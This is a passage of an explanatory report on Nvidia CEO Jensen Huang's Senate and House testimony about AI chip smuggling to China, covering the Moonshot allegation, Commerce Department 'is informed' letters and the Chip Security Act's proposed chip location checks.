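Republicans were as hostile as Democrats. Pete Ricketts told Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say," and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors. Katie Britt asked why Huang supported selling some chips to China even though he recognised the threat from Beijing. Huang replied that older generations of American technology should be free to compete abroad if the government allowed it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable" and said his mistakes looked more like arrogance than naivety.

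Huang accepted personal responsibility for the turmoil at Nvidia and described changes at the company. Besides the new chief compliance officer, Nvidia has created the post of vice president of global intelligence, and its chief security officer will report directly to Huang. This gives security staff more access to him, but it would be less useful in a case like this one, where his own contacts were part of the problem.

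The Justice Department was much less critical. On the day of the hearing, one of its officials told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Trump's November statement had covered only Huang. The department may not have finished investigating, since Trump posted during the hearing that the federal investigation of Nvidia "should be strong, tough, and concise", according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

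Shortly before the House transcript came out, Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission that its own inquiry into Huang's actions had found "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting. These are flaws serious enough that a company could publish a significant error in its accounts before catching it. Nvidia delayed its quarterly filing as a result. The disclosure concerns accounting and does not show that any chips were diverted.

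### What the testimony added on Moonshot

Huang's written statement to the Senate does not mention Moonshot, Kimi, Thailand, the GB300 or Kratsios. A search of news coverage of the two appearances found no report of a member of Congress raising the July accusation with him, though one may have done so during about 14 hours of questioning.

Scott came closest in his opening remarks, when he cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in "places like Singapore, Malaysia, and Thailand" to speed up their work on AI models (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). This closely resembles what Kratsios said about Moonshot in Thailand, but Scott did not name a company or add any evidence to the reports.

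Andy Kim, a Democrat, pressed Huang about companies that rent out computing power, including to customers who might have links to China's military. Huang said that identifying them was difficult because "they're not my customers". Similarly, if Moonshot had rented GB300s from a Thai data centre, Nvidia's customer would be the data centre, or the server maker that supplied it, and Nvidia might never learn who was using the machines.

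That reasonably explains why Nvidia might not have known, but the company may still have been able to find out. A chipmaker whose products are in short supply can ask buyers to identify their largest tenants as a condition of sale, much as BIS did for the H200. Nvidia would have lost some goodwill and perhaps some orders by doing so.

Huang repeated his case for open models, over which he had disagreed with some Trump officials in July. He told the Senate that they were "important to America's freedom to innovate" and could help researchers improve AI safety. He left out his earlier argument that American companies should be free to use Chinese ones. He said that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply, whatever the outcome.

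The testimony therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Kratsios's claim. Huang no longer disputes that smugglers get Nvidia's chips out, which removes one possible objection to it. But he refused to draw conclusions about Blackwells in China, and that covers Moonshot's alleged GB300s.

### What the Commerce Department had told Nvidia

Huang's defence depended on what Nvidia knew, so both parties in Congress wanted to know what the government had told the company. On 2 December, hours after the House interview, Scott wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, ordering the department to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Supermicro and asking for a list of every "is informed" letter BIS had sent since 1 January 2025.

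BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular product, customer or destination, even if the published rules do not. It can do this quickly and without telling the public, as it did for the A100 and H100 in 2022. A letter about Megaspeed would have made unlicensed sales to that company illegal from the day Nvidia received it.

Nvidia says no such letter existed. A spokesperson told the Financial Times in November that the company blocked Megaspeed voluntarily in June 2025, although Megaspeed was neither on the Entity List nor the subject of a letter. If Scott's list confirms this, Nvidia will have a better answer to the charge that it ignored the government, and Lutnick will have to explain why his department did not act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

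Even if Nvidia received no letter, it may have had other warning. In May 2025, the month before the block, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to a government timeline cited by Gioino. Such a request is not an accusation, but an experienced compliance team would take it as a sign of suspicion. That same month, Huang said in Taipei that there was no evidence of diversion. The timeline does not show whether the request came before he spoke or whether he knew about it.

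Scott's list may also start too late. Gioino raises the possibility that Washington had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, and a list beginning in January 2025 would leave out any letter sent in 2024.

Meeks asked the administration to explain why it had not told Nvidia about its national security concerns, vetted applications to export the H200 more carefully, or adopted new rules against smuggling. These are good questions, though they also suit a Democrat, since they move some of the blame from Nvidia to Trump's officials. If intelligence agencies thought Megaspeed was a threat, a short letter would have given Nvidia a clear legal duty to get a licence before selling to it.

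Lutnick agreed to testify in public on 17 December. The Banking Committee authorised a subpoena in case he did not turn up.

### The Chip Security Act

Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that Nvidia struggles to identify the eventual users of its chips. The Chip Security Act is meant to address part of that problem. The version that Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced in May 2025 would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that companies export advanced chips only if there is a way to check their location. Licence holders would also have to tell BIS if they received credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it.

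One way to check where a chip is located is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. It could be in Malaysia but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

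A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can delay a signal from a nearby chip. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from outside networks so that it never replies. A missing reply would still be useful, since BIS could ask the registered owner to produce the machine. In the scheme The Information described in 2025, smugglers moved servers after an inspection, and repeated checks would have exposed the move within days.

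Kratsios alleged that Moonshot rented GB300s in Thailand. Location checks would not have caught this, because they would have correctly shown that the chips were in Thailand. The checks would help only with servers moved to China.

#### Nvidia's objections and the reported change

Nvidia had opposed building controls into its hardware. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. He distinguished such features from optional software that the customer controls.

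The security argument is strong against a kill switch, which could let an attacker shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers. It is weaker against a timed reply that reveals only a chip's rough location, although any added feature can have flaws. Nvidia's more immediate worry was commercial, because Chinese officials already suspected the H20 of containing a tracking device, and a legal requirement to include one would have made the chips harder to sell in China.

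Nvidia has since built a voluntary system, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang presented to the Senate as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. He conceded that not all customers or countries would accept it. This is a serious weakness, because a smuggler's front company would refuse the checks even if honest cloud companies agreed to them. Making the checks compulsory would close that gap but might send some lawful foreign buyers to other suppliers.

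After the House interview, Moolenaar said Huang had softened his stance on legislation against smuggling and dropped his argument that it was "fake news", according to a Financial Times report relayed by TechSpot. Moolenaar wants such legislation, so he had reason to present Huang as coming to support it. In a written statement two days later, Huang called for industry and government to work "in partnership" and offered to share information, but he did not endorse any bill.

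The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. Warren and other members of the Banking Committee had been pressing since at least June for a vote on bipartisan legislation to keep advanced chips from China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). At the December hearing, Scott told Huang he hoped for "full throated" support for export control measures in the annual defence bill, and mentioned proposals by McCormick, Banks and Ricketts. Scott agreed that day to attach three bills to the defence bill, but it was unclear whether the Chip Security Act would be one of them.
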